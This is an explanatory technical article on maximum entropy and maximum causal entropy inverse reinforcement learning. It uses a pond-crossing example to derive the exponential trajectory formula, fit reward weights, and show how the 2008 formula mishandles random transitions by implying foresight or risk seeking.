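# Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning in deterministic and stochastic environments

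## What is being inferred, and from what data?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. The goals are expressed as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action. The data are demonstrations, which are recorded runs of a person, an animal or a machine doing the task. Brian Ziebart, Andrew Bagnell and Anind Dey published one IRL method, maximum causal entropy IRL (MCE IRL), in 2010. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL. MCE IRL grew out of maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt IRL), which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built to model the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The two methods agree when every action has one certain outcome, but they generally differ when outcomes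 are random.

An engineer who only wants a machine to repeat what an expert did can skip the reward and fit a direct mapping from situations to actions. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, distinguish this approach, behavioural cloning, from IRL, which looks for the objective behind the actions. Finding the objective is worth the extra effort when conditions change. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as an example. Replaying an expert's trajectory fails because the traffic differs every time, but a description of how the expert trades speed against distance from other cars still applies. They added that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down that trade-off themselves.

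### The decision problem

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. For example, suppose a walker at a gate wants to reach a hut on the other side of a frozen pond. The possible states are the gate, the hut and the water. At the gate, the walker has three actions: take a path through the woods, take a path across a field, or cross the ice. Each path takes 20 minutes and ends at the hut. Crossing the ice takes 10 minutes if it holds. If it breaks, the walker falls into the water, where the only action is to wade on to the hut, which takes another 10 minutes. At the hut, the walker can only wait.

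The transition probabilities T(s'|s,a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. In midwinter the ice always holds, so T(hut|gate, ice) = 1 and the transitions are deterministic, meaning that each action in each state leads to exactly one next state. In March the ice gives way one time in five, so T(hut|gate, ice) = 0.8 and T(water|gate, ice) = 0.2, and the same action in the same state can lead to two different walks.

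Two more quantities complete the model. The horizon is the number of decisions, here two, though it may be infinite. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent's return is the discounted total

r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. A policy, written π(a|s), is the probability of each action given the current state. With a finite horizon it may also depend on the time step, since a walker with one decision left may have reason to choose differently from a walker with ten. For the pond, γ = 1 will do, because nothing much hangs on whether a soaking comes now or ten minutes from now.

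A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results. Its probability under a policy is a product:

P(trajectory) = P₀(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) T(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) T(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

where P₀ is the probability of the starting state. Suppose that in March the walker takes the ice on half of all trips. The trajectory "gate, ice, water, wade on, hut" then has probability 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.1. The 0.5 comes from the walker and the 0.2 from the ice.

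The agent controls only the policy factors in the product, not the transition factors. A walker can choose to cross the ice, but no policy can raise the share of dry crossings above four in five. In midwinter the distinction makes no difference, because every transition factor in a feasible trajectory equals 1, so choosing the actions determines the trajectory.

### Running the problem backwards

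IRL infers the reward from observed behaviour and everything in the MDP except the reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward. The basic version of IRL therefore assumes the transition probabilities are known, so the observer of the walker knows how often the ice breaks.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes observing the agent's full policy from observing only trajectories drawn from it. For the walker, observing the full policy would mean knowing the exact probability of each route, while observing trajectories would mean having a notebook with, say, forty recorded trips. Real data consist of trajectories. The full policy is a useful idealisation because any ambiguity that remains when the policy is known perfectly will also remain with any number of recorded trips.

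The problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not single out one reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace this observation to Stuart Russell in 1998 and note that it holds even under perfect information about optimal behaviour. Amin and Singh, who credit Andrew Ng and Russell with making the same point in 2000, distinguish three causes. The first is that a reward that is the same for every state and action makes every behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with whatever the walker does. The second is that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant everywhere, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Adding a constant has no effect on them here because every walk has the same number of decisions. If some walks could end early, adding a positive constant would favour the longer ones. Amin and Singh regard this second ambiguity as superficial, a matter of the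 units in which the reward is written.

The remaining cause is harder to dismiss. Suppose that the walker takes the ice on every trip in March, and that the reward is −1 per minute and −c per soaking. A path takes 20 minutes. The ice takes 12 minutes on average, 10 for the crossing plus a one-in-five chance of 10 more, and the risk of a soaking adds an expected penalty of 0.2c. Taking the ice is therefore optimal whenever 12 + 0.2c is at most 20, which holds for every c up to 40. Even with unlimited data from this pond, an observer cannot distinguish a walker who barely minds the water from one who would walk an extra half hour to avoid a soaking, though the two would choose differently on thinner ice.

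Behaviour that varies from trip to trip causes the opposite problem. If the walker takes the ice half the time and a path the other half, and the observer assumes that every choice was optimal, the routes must be equally good. The only rewards of this form that fit are the one with c = 40 and its rescalings, including the all-zero reward. A person who sometimes picks the slower route out of habit or inattention would then appear to equate a soaking with exactly forty minutes. Abbeel and Ng allowed for imperfect experts by assuming only that the demonstrator tries to maximise the reward, "without necessarily succeeding". Under that assumption, something other than strict optimality has to connect the reward to the data.

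### Matching features

Their connection runs through features, chosen measurements of states and actions. For the walker, two will serve: minutes spent and soakings suffered. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is linear in the features, so that r(s,a) = w · φ(s,a), where φ(s,a) is the list of measurements and w an unknown list of weights. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of these measurements along a trajectory. Because expectation is linear too, the weights come outside it:

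expected return = E[Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ,aₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ)] = w · μ(π)

where μ(π) stands for the feature expectations. A policy's expected return therefore depends on the policy only through μ(π), and two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same expected return for every possible w. An imitator who matches the demonstrator's feature expectations does as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standard, without ever learning what that standard is.

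The walker crosses the ice on half the March trips and averages 16 minutes and 0.1 soakings. The average reward is −19 if the true weights are −1 per minute and −30 per soaking, and −16.5 if they are −1 and −5. Under either set of weights, any other policy with the same averages earns the same reward.

In practice, the observer estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations by averaging over recorded trajectories, so the match is only approximate. Abbeel and Ng show that if the two lists of feature expectations are within a distance ε of each other, and the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, the expected returns differ by at most ε. The argument also holds in stochastic environments, and one of their test environments was a 128-by-128 grid in which each attempted move had a 30% chance of failing and producing a random move instead.

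The guarantee covers only what the features measure. If the walker also cares about a bull in the field, an imitator who matches minutes and soakings may still cross the field far too often. Abbeel and Ng bound this loss as well. When the true reward departs from a linear function of the features, the shortfall is at most proportional to the largest departure. They also state that their algorithm need not recover the true reward, since the guarantee depends only on matching the features. This is enough for imitation, but it is a weaker result than the name "inverse reinforcement learning" suggests, and anyone who wants the reward itself, for instance to predict behaviour at another pond, needs more.

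Matching also doesn't determine which policy to use. Matching the walker's two features fixes the share of trips over the ice at one half, but the woods and the field take equally long and are equally dry, so any division of the other half between them fits. Abbeel and Ng's procedure finds a match, if necessary by mixing several policies and drawing one at random at the start of each run. Ziebart and colleagues objected that many mixtures satisfy the same constraint and that the procedure offers no principle for choosing among them. An imitator who took the woods on every trip that avoided the ice would match the features, but the data don't support that preference for the woods over the field.

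### Choosing the least committed distribution

To rule out such unsupported preferences, Ziebart and colleagues turned to a principle from statistical physics. It needs a measure of how uncertain a probability distribution is, and the usual one is Shannon entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and it reaches its maximum of log n when all n possible outcomes are equally likely. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

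The maximum entropy principle, due to the physicist Edwin Jaynes, is a rule for assigning probabilities on partial information: among all the distributions consistent with what one knows, take the one with the highest entropy. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, described the result as the distribution that "assumes the least". When the information consists of averages, the answer always has the same form. If the known facts are the average values of some quantities f₁, f₂ and so on, then

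p(x) = exp(λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + …) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and each constant λ takes whatever value reproduces the corresponding average.

Jaynes also devised a problem about a die, which van Enk (2014) calls a simple illustration of the procedure in *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics*. If the die's throws average 4.5 instead of the fair 3.5, the maximum entropy distribution gives the faces from one to six probabilities of about 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.35. A die that showed only fours and fives, equally often, would also average 4.5, but choosing that distribution would rule out the other four faces without evidence.

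In IRL the known averages are the feature expectations. Each of these policies for the walker in March matches them:

| Woods | Field | Ice | Expected minutes | Expected soakings | Entropy of the choice at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 16 | 0.1 | 1.00 bit |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 16 | 0.1 | 1.36 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 16 | 0.1 | 1.50 bits |

The principle selects the last, which treats the two paths alike because the features do not distinguish them. Matching each average introduces a constant λ, and Gleave and Toyer show that in IRL these constants can be read as the weights of a reward function. Applying the principle to whole trajectories gives the exponential formula of the 2008 method.

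Jaynes defended the maximum entropy principle by arguing that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, which requires a rule that leaves no room for personal preference. Gleave and Toyer mention a different defence, in which an adversary may pick the true distribution from among those that fit the data. The maximum entropy distribution then minimises the expected logarithmic loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what happens. Both arguments concern what an observer should believe. IRL also uses the resulting distribution as a model of the demonstrator, but neither argument is evidence that people choose their routes this way.

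The recipe is also incomplete, because "maximise the entropy" does not specify which entropy, or given what information. The table gives the entropy of the choice at the gate, but in March the ice is a second source of uncertainty. The entropy of the whole trajectory under the last policy is about 1.86 bits, of which 0.36 come from the ice. One could instead measure the uncertainty about the walker's action given the full record of states. An observer who knows that the walker ended up in the water knows which route the walker took, but the walker did not have that information when deciding at the gate. Causal entropy, the quantity in the name of the 2010 method, counts only the uncertainty of each action given what the agent knows when it acts. At this pond all of these measures favour the same policy, because the features already fix how often the walker takes the ice. Where the features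 leave that share open, the measures can favour different policies.

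## Why is the trajectory formula exact when transitions are deterministic?

In midwinter the ice always holds, so the walker's actions determine the rest of the walk. Gleave and Toyer split the entropy of a trajectory into the causal entropy of the actions and a term for the uncertainty of the transitions. With deterministic transitions like these, the second term is zero, so maximising the entropy of whole trajectories, as MaxEnt IRL does, also maximises the causal entropy.

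### Deriving the exponential form

Write τ for a trajectory, φ(τ) for its total of each feature, and μ̂ for the average of these totals over the demonstrations. The candidates are all probability distributions P over the feasible trajectories from a fixed starting state. MaxEnt IRL solves this problem:

maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

subject to Σ P(τ) φ(τ) = μ̂ and Σ P(τ) = 1

The sums run over feasible trajectories, and from here on the logarithms are natural ones, which only changes the unit of entropy. The usual way to solve such a problem is to form a Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier in front. With a list of multipliers w for the features and a single multiplier ν for the total probability, it is

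L = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + w · (Σ P(τ) φ(τ) − μ̂) + ν (Σ P(τ) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each P(τ) is zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 + w · φ(τ) + ν = 0

Solving for P(τ) gives exp(w · φ(τ)) × exp(ν − 1). The second factor is the same for every trajectory, and its only job is to make the probabilities add up to 1. Therefore

P(τ) = exp(w · φ(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w · φ(τ))

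The normalising sum Z(w) is the partition function. Exponentials are positive, so no probability is negative. Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so this is the unique maximum-entropy distribution that matches the features.

If the reward is linear in the features, w · φ(τ) is the trajectory's total reward, and the formula becomes exp(total reward)/Z. Some papers, including an extended abstract by Ziebart and colleagues, put a minus sign in the exponent because their weights measure costs. The formula gives a distribution over trajectories for a single weight vector. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) misleadingly introduces the method as a search for a distribution over reward functions, although the procedure it then describes estimates only one weight vector.

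Suppose three routes have total rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so Z is 11.11 and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ratio of any two probabilities depends only on the difference in reward, since Z cancels:

P(τ₁) / P(τ₂) = exp(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂))

Each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's odds by e, about 2.72. Adding 5 to all three rewards doesn't change the probabilities, but doubling the rewards to 4, 2 and 0 changes them to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The scale of the reward therefore determines how consistently the demonstrator picks the better route, whereas under strict optimality it was only a choice of units.

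The formula also lets us infer the reward from the midwinter walker's choices. The ice saves 10 minutes over either path, so with a reward of −c per minute, the formula gives crossing the ice a probability of 1/(1 + 2 exp(−10c)). If the walker takes the ice on half of all trips, c must be log(2)/10, or about 0.07 per minute. If the walker takes it on nine trips in ten, c is about 0.29.

### From trajectories to actions

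The trajectory formula treats the agent as if it sampled a whole trajectory at once. An agent actually picks one action at a time, so the formula is a usable model of behaviour only if some policy produces the same distribution over trajectories.

With a fixed start and deterministic transitions, any distribution over feasible trajectories can be produced by some policy, because choosing a sequence of actions is choosing a trajectory. (A trajectory records actions as well as states, so the woods and the field count as two trajectories even though both lead from the gate to the hut.) At each step, the policy chooses an action with probability equal to the fraction of trajectories, weighted by probability, that continue with that action among those matching the states and actions so far. Multiplying these fractions along a trajectory gives its original probability.

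For an arbitrary distribution over trajectories, the rule for choosing actions may have to depend on earlier states and actions. Suppose a commuter takes road 1 or 2 to a café, then road 3 or 4 to work, and always follows road 1 with road 3 and road 2 with road 4. The choice at the café depends on how the commuter got there, so no policy of the form π(a|s) can reproduce the pattern, even with a separate rule for each time step.

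The MaxEnt distribution never needs this memory, because its reward is a sum over steps. What has happened so far multiplies the weight of every possible continuation by the same factor, which drops out when the agent compares actions. Let Zₜ(s) be the sum of exp(remaining reward) over all ways to continue from state s at decision t, and set it to 1 after the last decision. Working backwards from the end,

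Zₜ(s) = Σ exp(r(s,a)) Zₜ₊₁(s′)

πₜ(a|s) = exp(r(s,a)) Zₜ₊₁(s′) / Zₜ(s)

where the sum runs over the actions a and s′ is the one state that a leads to. Along a trajectory, the Z in the numerator of each step cancels the Z in the denominator of the next. The product of the action probabilities is then exp(total reward)/Z₀(s₀), and Z₀(s₀) is the partition function. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis on sampling complex objects through sequences of decisions, uses the same cancellation, written with logarithms, to prove the formula for deterministic, undiscounted problems with a finite horizon.

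### Actions that keep more options open

The probability of an action depends on all the trajectories that follow it, including those with low reward. Suppose turning right at a junction leads to one trajectory, while turning left leads to a second junction and then to one of two trajectories. If all three trajectories have a total reward of 0, each gets probability 1/3, so the agent turns left with probability 2/3.

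Earlier probabilistic IRL models instead give each action a probability proportional to exp(Q*(s,a)), where Q*(s,a) is the expected reward from taking a and then acting optimally. The best achievable reward is 0 on either side of the junction, so these models give each turn a probability of 1/2 and each of the two trajectories on the left a probability of 1/4.

Ziebart and colleagues used a road map of this kind to argue for their own formula, pointing out that the action-based probabilities change on the return trip. If the two left-hand routes share only their first stretch, a driver coming the other way chooses among all three routes at the start, so each gets 1/3. They identified the problem as label bias, a term from the literature on labelling sequences. The action-based model divides probability only among trajectories that branch off at the same point, so those in heavily branched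 regions get less.

Label bias can also reverse a ranking. Give the two left-hand trajectories a reward of 1 each and the right-hand one 0.9:

| Trajectory | Total reward | Trajectory formula | Best-value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then first road | 1.0 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Left, then second road | 1.0 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Right | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The best-value model makes the worst trajectory the most likely one. The trajectory formula cannot do this because it always gives trajectories with higher total reward a higher probability.

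Weighting each trajectory separately can distort the probabilities of results when only the end result matters. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, considered a program that builds molecules one fragment at a time. If two orders of assembly lead to the same molecule, the formula gives each order its full weight, and the program produces the molecule twice as often as its reward warrants. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) gives the general rule that the probability of an end state is proportional to its reward term times the number of paths that lead to it. The distortion disappears when every result has exactly one path, as when a program writes a sequence one symbol at a time from left to right. For other cases, Deleu and colleagues lower the reward of each path so that all the paths to one result share a single weight.

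A similar problem arises in route choice. Suppose an observer records the walker's field path as two paths, one along each edge of the field. The walker still takes the ice half the time, but the model now has three dry routes instead of two, so the fitted cost rises from 0.07 to 0.11 per minute. If the observer had instead counted the woods and the field as a single dry route, the fitted cost would have been zero. The formula is exact for a particular list of trajectories, and the inferred reward depends on how the observer drew up that list.

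### What exactness requires

The formula gives the true trajectory probabilities of a policy when transitions are deterministic, the initial state is fixed, the partition function is finite and the agent does not discount later rewards. Osa and colleagues list the need for deterministic transitions as one of the main theoretical drawbacks of MaxEnt IRL. The 2008 paper gave only an approximation for random transitions.

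The formula also requires a fixed start state. Suppose that half of all trips begin at A, which has one route, and half at B, which has three, and that every route has a reward of 0. A single partition function over all four routes would give each a probability of 1/4, which implies that three-quarters of trips begin at B. The agent doesn't choose where to begin, so the reward shouldn't affect the distribution of start states. Conditioning on the start state, with a separate Z for each one, corrects this. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) defines Z as a sum over the trajectories that begin at the start state.

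The sum must also leave out infeasible trajectories. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) restricts Z to trajectories consistent with the dynamics. Without that restriction, the formula would assign some probability to impossible routes, such as a one-minute flight over the pond.

With a finite horizon and finitely many actions, Z is a finite sum and raises no difficulty. Without a time limit it can be infinite. Suppose a driver at a junction can leave for free or drive round either of two loops that return to the junction, at a cost of c per loop. There are 2ⁿ trajectories with n loops, each with reward −nc, so

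Z = 1 + 2 exp(−c) + (2 exp(−c))² + …

At a cost of c = 1, the sum is about 3.78. At c = 0.5 it is infinite, even though every loop has a negative reward, because the number of trips grows with length faster than their weights shrink. The sum is finite only when c is greater than log 2, or about 0.69. Ziebart and colleagues noted that the sum can be infinite, but not at the fitted reward weights if the demonstrations reach their destination in finitely many steps. In the example, the expected number of loops grows without limit as c falls towards log 2, so any finite average number of loops in the data corresponds to some c above log 2.

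If Z is a plain sum over trajectories, it is infinite for infinite-horizon problems with discounted rewards, although their paper also lists these among the cases where Z converges. Discounting keeps every return above some fixed number, so each of the infinitely many trajectories adds at least some fixed positive amount to Z.

Discounting causes problems with a finite horizon as well, because trajectories with equal returns can have different probabilities. At the junction with three trajectories of reward 0, setting γ = 0.5 makes the discounted form of MCE IRL give less weight to the later choice on the left, so the probability of turning left falls from 0.67 to about 0.59. The trajectory on the right then has a probability of about 0.41, and the two on the left have about 0.29 each.

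Gleave and Toyer recover the exponential form with a discounted likelihood, which raises each action probability to the power γᵗ. In the example, all three trajectories get a value of 0.41, but these values add up to 1.24, so they are not probabilities. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead discount the features and divide by the sum over trajectories. The resulting values add up to 1, but in effect they describe an undiscounted agent whose rewards shrink with time, which is a different model of the demonstrator.

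### Fitting the weights

The derivation leaves the weights to be found. One way is to solve the feature-matching equations directly, and another is to choose the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. For this formula the two give the same answer. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

ℓ(w) = w · μ̂ − log Z(w)

so the data enter only through their average features. Differentiating log Z gives

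∇ log Z(w) = Σ φ(τ) exp(w · φ(τ)) / Z(w) = E_w[φ(τ)]

which is the list of feature totals the model expects under weights w. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

∇ℓ(w) = μ̂ − E_w[φ(τ)]

or demonstrated minus expected feature counts. It is zero exactly when the features match, which was the constraint in the original problem.

Differentiating log Z again gives the covariance matrix of the features. Along any direction u in the space of weights, the second derivative is the variance of u · φ(τ), and a variance is never negative. So log Z is convex, and ℓ, a linear function minus a convex one, is concave. It has no false peaks, and climbing the gradient in suitably small steps leads to the highest likelihood. The only flat directions are those in which u · φ(τ) is the same for every feasible trajectory. If one feature counted the walker's decisions, for example, it would equal 2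 on every walk, and no amount of data could determine its weight. (Both the 2008 paper and Snoswell and colleagues call the log-likelihood itself convex. It is the negative log-likelihood that is convex.)

Suppose the three routes have feature values of 2, 1 and 0, and the starting weight is 1, which gives the rewards used earlier. The model's expected feature value is then about 1.575. If the driver took the routes six times, three times and once in ten recorded trips, the observed average is 1.5. The gradient is 1.5 − 1.575 = −0.075, so fitting lowers the weight, to about 0.83. The fitted probabilities are 0.62, 0.27 and 0.12, compared with observed shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Fitting matches the feature's average, but not necessarily the frequency of each route.

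The procedure has no finite solution when the demonstrator is perfectly consistent. If the walker took the ice on all forty midwinter trips, the demonstrated average is 10 minutes. Any finite cost per minute leaves some probability on the 20-minute paths, so the model's average always stays above 10 and the likelihood keeps rising as c grows. Ziebart and colleagues mention a remedy from work by Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire, which is to allow for error in the demonstrated averages. This amounts to subtracting a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the weights. If the average may be off by half a minute, c comes out at about 0.36, a value that depends as much on the size of the allowance as on the walker's behavior.

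Computing the expected features takes the most computation. Two actions and twenty decisions already give more than a million trajectories, so summing over them one by one soon becomes impossible. The backward recursion for Zₜ(s) avoids this by working through states instead of trajectories. A forward pass then applies the resulting action probabilities from the initial state and adds up the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying these visits by each state's features and summing over states gives the expected totals.

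The 2008 algorithm approximated an infinite horizon by using the same action probabilities at every time step. Snoswell and colleagues found that the published algorithms compute visit frequencies only approximately, and the original authors confirmed this to them. Snoswell and colleagues then developed an exact version that also handles demonstrations of different lengths, and it learned better rewards than the approximate ones in their experiments. Its running time at first grew with the square of the longest demonstration's length. They made the growth linear by adding a dummy state that pads shorter demonstrations to that length without changing the fitted reward.

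## What goes wrong when transitions are random?

In March the walker decides whether to step onto the ice, but not whether it holds. A formula that gives each complete walk a probability has to combine the walker's choice with the behaviour of the ice. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues combined them by multiplying each trajectory's weight by the probabilities of its transitions:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) × T(s₁|s₀,a₀) × T(s₂|s₁,a₁) × … / Z

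Here R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, and Z is the sum of the numerators over all feasible trajectories from the start state. With deterministic transitions, every T equals 1 and this dynamics-weighted formula reduces to the earlier one. With random transitions, weighting whole trajectories by reward and dividing by a single Z changes how often chance events occur, which an agent cannot do. This happens even though the formula includes the product of the trajectory's transition probabilities, as the true probability under any policy does.

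### The assumption behind the formula

The 2008 derivation starts by supposing that chance has already made its choices. An outcome sample o fixes in advance where every action would lead. Given o, the problem is deterministic, so the exponential formula applies to the trajectories that agree with o. Averaging over outcome samples gives

P(τ) = Σ P(o) exp(R(τ)) / Z(o)

where the sum runs over the samples that agree with τ. Ziebart and colleagues considered this mixture intractable in general. They therefore assumed that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that Z(o) is the same for every o. A constant Z comes outside the sum, and what remains is the total probability of the samples that agree with τ. That total is the product of the transition probabilities, which gives the dynamics-weighted formula.

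The pond example violates the assumption, because Z(o) is far from constant. Suppose each minute lowers the walker's reward by log(2)/10, the value fitted to the midwinter trips, and a soaking is as bad as 30 extra minutes. A wet crossing takes 20 minutes, including the wade to the hut, so with the soaking it is as bad as 50 minutes. The exponential weights are then 1/4 for each path, 1/2 for a dry crossing and 1/32 for a wet one. Adding the weights of the three routes gives Z(o) = 1 if the ice is going to hold and 17/32 if it is going to break.

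Even if the mixture were easy to compute, it would have a deeper problem, because it makes the walker's choice depend on an event that has not happened yet. The walker crosses on half of the trips when the ice is going to hold, but on only one in 17 when it is going to break. The derivation therefore assumes foresight before it makes any approximation.

Under the dynamics-weighted formula, the walker still behaves as if it had this foresight. The ice gets a total weight of 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/32, or about 0.41, compared with 0.5 for the two paths together. The walker therefore crosses the ice on about 45% of trips, and only one in 65 of those crossings ends in the water, although the true probability is one in five.

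### Action probabilities from the formula

To predict an agent's next action, an observer needs the probability of each possible action. The 2008 paper calculated this by summing the formula over every trajectory that begins with that action. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, called this kind of model a latent CRF, after conditional random fields, which label a sequence using all of its observations at once. They objected that a conditional random field treats future observations as known, whereas an agent learns the next state only after acting. Summing over the future states afterwards does not remove that assumption.

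The sum has a backward recursion like the one for deterministic transitions. Let Zₜ(s) be the total weight of all continuations from state s at decision t, with each continuation's transition probabilities included. Then

Zₜ(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s,a)) Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) Zₜ₊₁(s′)

Write V for log Z, and Q(s,a) for the logarithm of the part of the sum that belongs to action a. Dropping the time index, the recursion becomes

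Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) exp(V(s′))

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a))

and the action probabilities are exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). The backward pass of the 2008 algorithm computes these quantities without the logarithms. The soft Bellman recursion of the 2010 method differs in one place: it uses the plain average of V(s′) where this one has the logarithm of the average of exp(V(s′)).

Dividing the formula into its steps shows what it does to chance. Each step contributes an action probability and a next-state probability, and the next-state probability is

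P(s′|s,a) = T(s′|s,a) exp(V(s′)) / Σₓ T(x|s,a) exp(V(x))

where x runs over the possible next states. States with better prospects become more likely than the dynamics allow, and states with worse prospects become less likely. The result equals the true T only if all the states that can follow an action have the same V. So a policy can reproduce the formula's distribution exactly when chance never affects the agent's prospects, as measured by V. Deterministic transitions meet this condition trivially. So does randomness that changes nothing of consequence, such as which way the walker's hat blows.

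When start states were random, using a separate normalizer Z for each one corrected the same fault. A random transition is in effect a new start partway through a trajectory, but the dynamics-weighted formula has no separate Z for each state the transition could lead to.

An observer can discard the distorted next-state probabilities and keep only the action probabilities, which form a policy, but following that policy doesn't reproduce the distribution it came from. A walker who followed it in March would cross on 45% of trips, as the formula predicts, but would get wet on one crossing in five, 13 times as often as the formula predicts. The 2008 algorithm takes action probabilities from the formula in its backward pass, then counts state visits under the true transitions in its forward pass. Snoswell and colleagues traced the algorithm's approximate gradients in stochastic problems to this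 kind of heuristic.

### Luck at a fixed price

Moving the transition probabilities into the exponent gives another view of the error:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ) + Σ log T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)) / Z

The formula now treats an unlikely transition as an action with a penalty of −log T, which is 0 for a certain transition, 0.69 for a coin toss, 4.6 for a one-in-a-hundred chance and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million chance. If the outcome is worth more than the penalty, the formula treats the agent as able to accept the penalty and get the outcome. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues described the agent in the latent CRF as "paying" to ignore the true randomness, and blamed this for the model's weaker predictions in a simulated pursuit game.

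Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with an example they simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a safe route that always reaches a state worth 1. It can also take a shortcut, which reaches the same state with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Without discounting, the dynamics-weighted formula gives three trajectories these weights:

| Trajectory | Reward | Transition probability | Weight | Probability |
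|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 1 | 1 | e | 2/3 |
| Shortcut, lucky | 1 | 1/2 | e/2 | 1/3 |
| Shortcut, unlucky | −100 | 1/2 | e⁻¹⁰⁰/2 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Under the formula's distribution, the agent takes the shortcut a third of the time and almost never gets the bad outcome. Under any real policy, the two shortcut trajectories would be equally likely. An agent that took the shortcut with probability 1/3 would have an expected reward of about −15.8, but the formula's distribution has an expected reward of 1.

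An agent that averages over outcomes values the shortcut at (1 − 100)/2 = −49.5. If it also chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value, the odds of it taking the shortcut rather than the safe route are exp(−49.5 − 1), a probability of about 10⁻²².

Adding a penalty to the safe route makes the difference clearer. Under the formula, the lucky shortcut becomes more likely than the safe route once the penalty exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, because the coin toss lowers the shortcut's log probability by that amount. The averaging agent prefers the shortcut only when the penalty exceeds 50.5. At a penalty of 5, the formula gives the lucky shortcut a probability of about 0.99. As Gleave and Toyer point out, no policy can make a trajectory more likely than the transitions it depends on, so the true probability can't exceed 0.5.

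Discounting has a similar effect, because the safe route takes an extra step. Gleave and Toyer state that the formula favours the shortcut when the discount factor is small enough. If the agent receives the reward on arrival, the safe route is worth γ and the lucky shortcut is worth 1. The formula then favours the shortcut when 1 − γ exceeds log 2, that is, when γ is below about 0.31, even though the safe route has the higher expected return at every value of γ.

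The task suite *DERAIL* (2020) includes this example, called RiskyPath, as a test for algorithms that learn from demonstrations. It describes the simpler model exp(R(τ))/Z, which has no transition factors, as implying that the demonstrator can control the environment well enough to follow any high-reward trajectory. In the example, that model ignores how much a trajectory depends on luck and gives the shortcut a probability of 1/2. Including the transition factors reduces the weight of trajectories that depend on luck, but not by enough.

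### An agent that seeks risk

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function u, and assume that an agent maximises expected utility. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. For the utility function u(x) = exp(x), the certainty equivalent of a gamble X is

log E[exp(X)]

The recursion uses this term for the next state. The exponential curves upward, so an extra unit of reward adds more utility when the reward is already high, and an agent with this utility values a gamble at more than its average. The shortcut's average reward is −49.5, but its certainty equivalent is 1 − log 2, or about 0.31.

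Replacing the sum over actions in the recursion with a maximum gives the policy that maximises E[exp(return)]. With the sum, the agent values chance outcomes in the same way but also varies its actions. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derived the same recursion by a different route and called the behaviour "risk seeking", because one very good outcome can dominate an action's value even when likelier outcomes are terrible.

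If the outcomes of each action differ in value by much less than 1, the certainty equivalent is close to their average value plus half the variance. The variance term is then small, and the formula is a fair approximation. The 2008 assumption of limited randomness describes this case. But whether the differences are small depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes the modelled demonstrator more consistent, but it also multiplies the reward from a lucky outcome by 10, while the penalty for that outcome's low probability stays at −log T. For very large rewards, only the best possible outcome of each action counts. The formula therefore cannot represent a demonstrator who is both consistent and cautious about risk.

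### A bonus for uncertain outcomes

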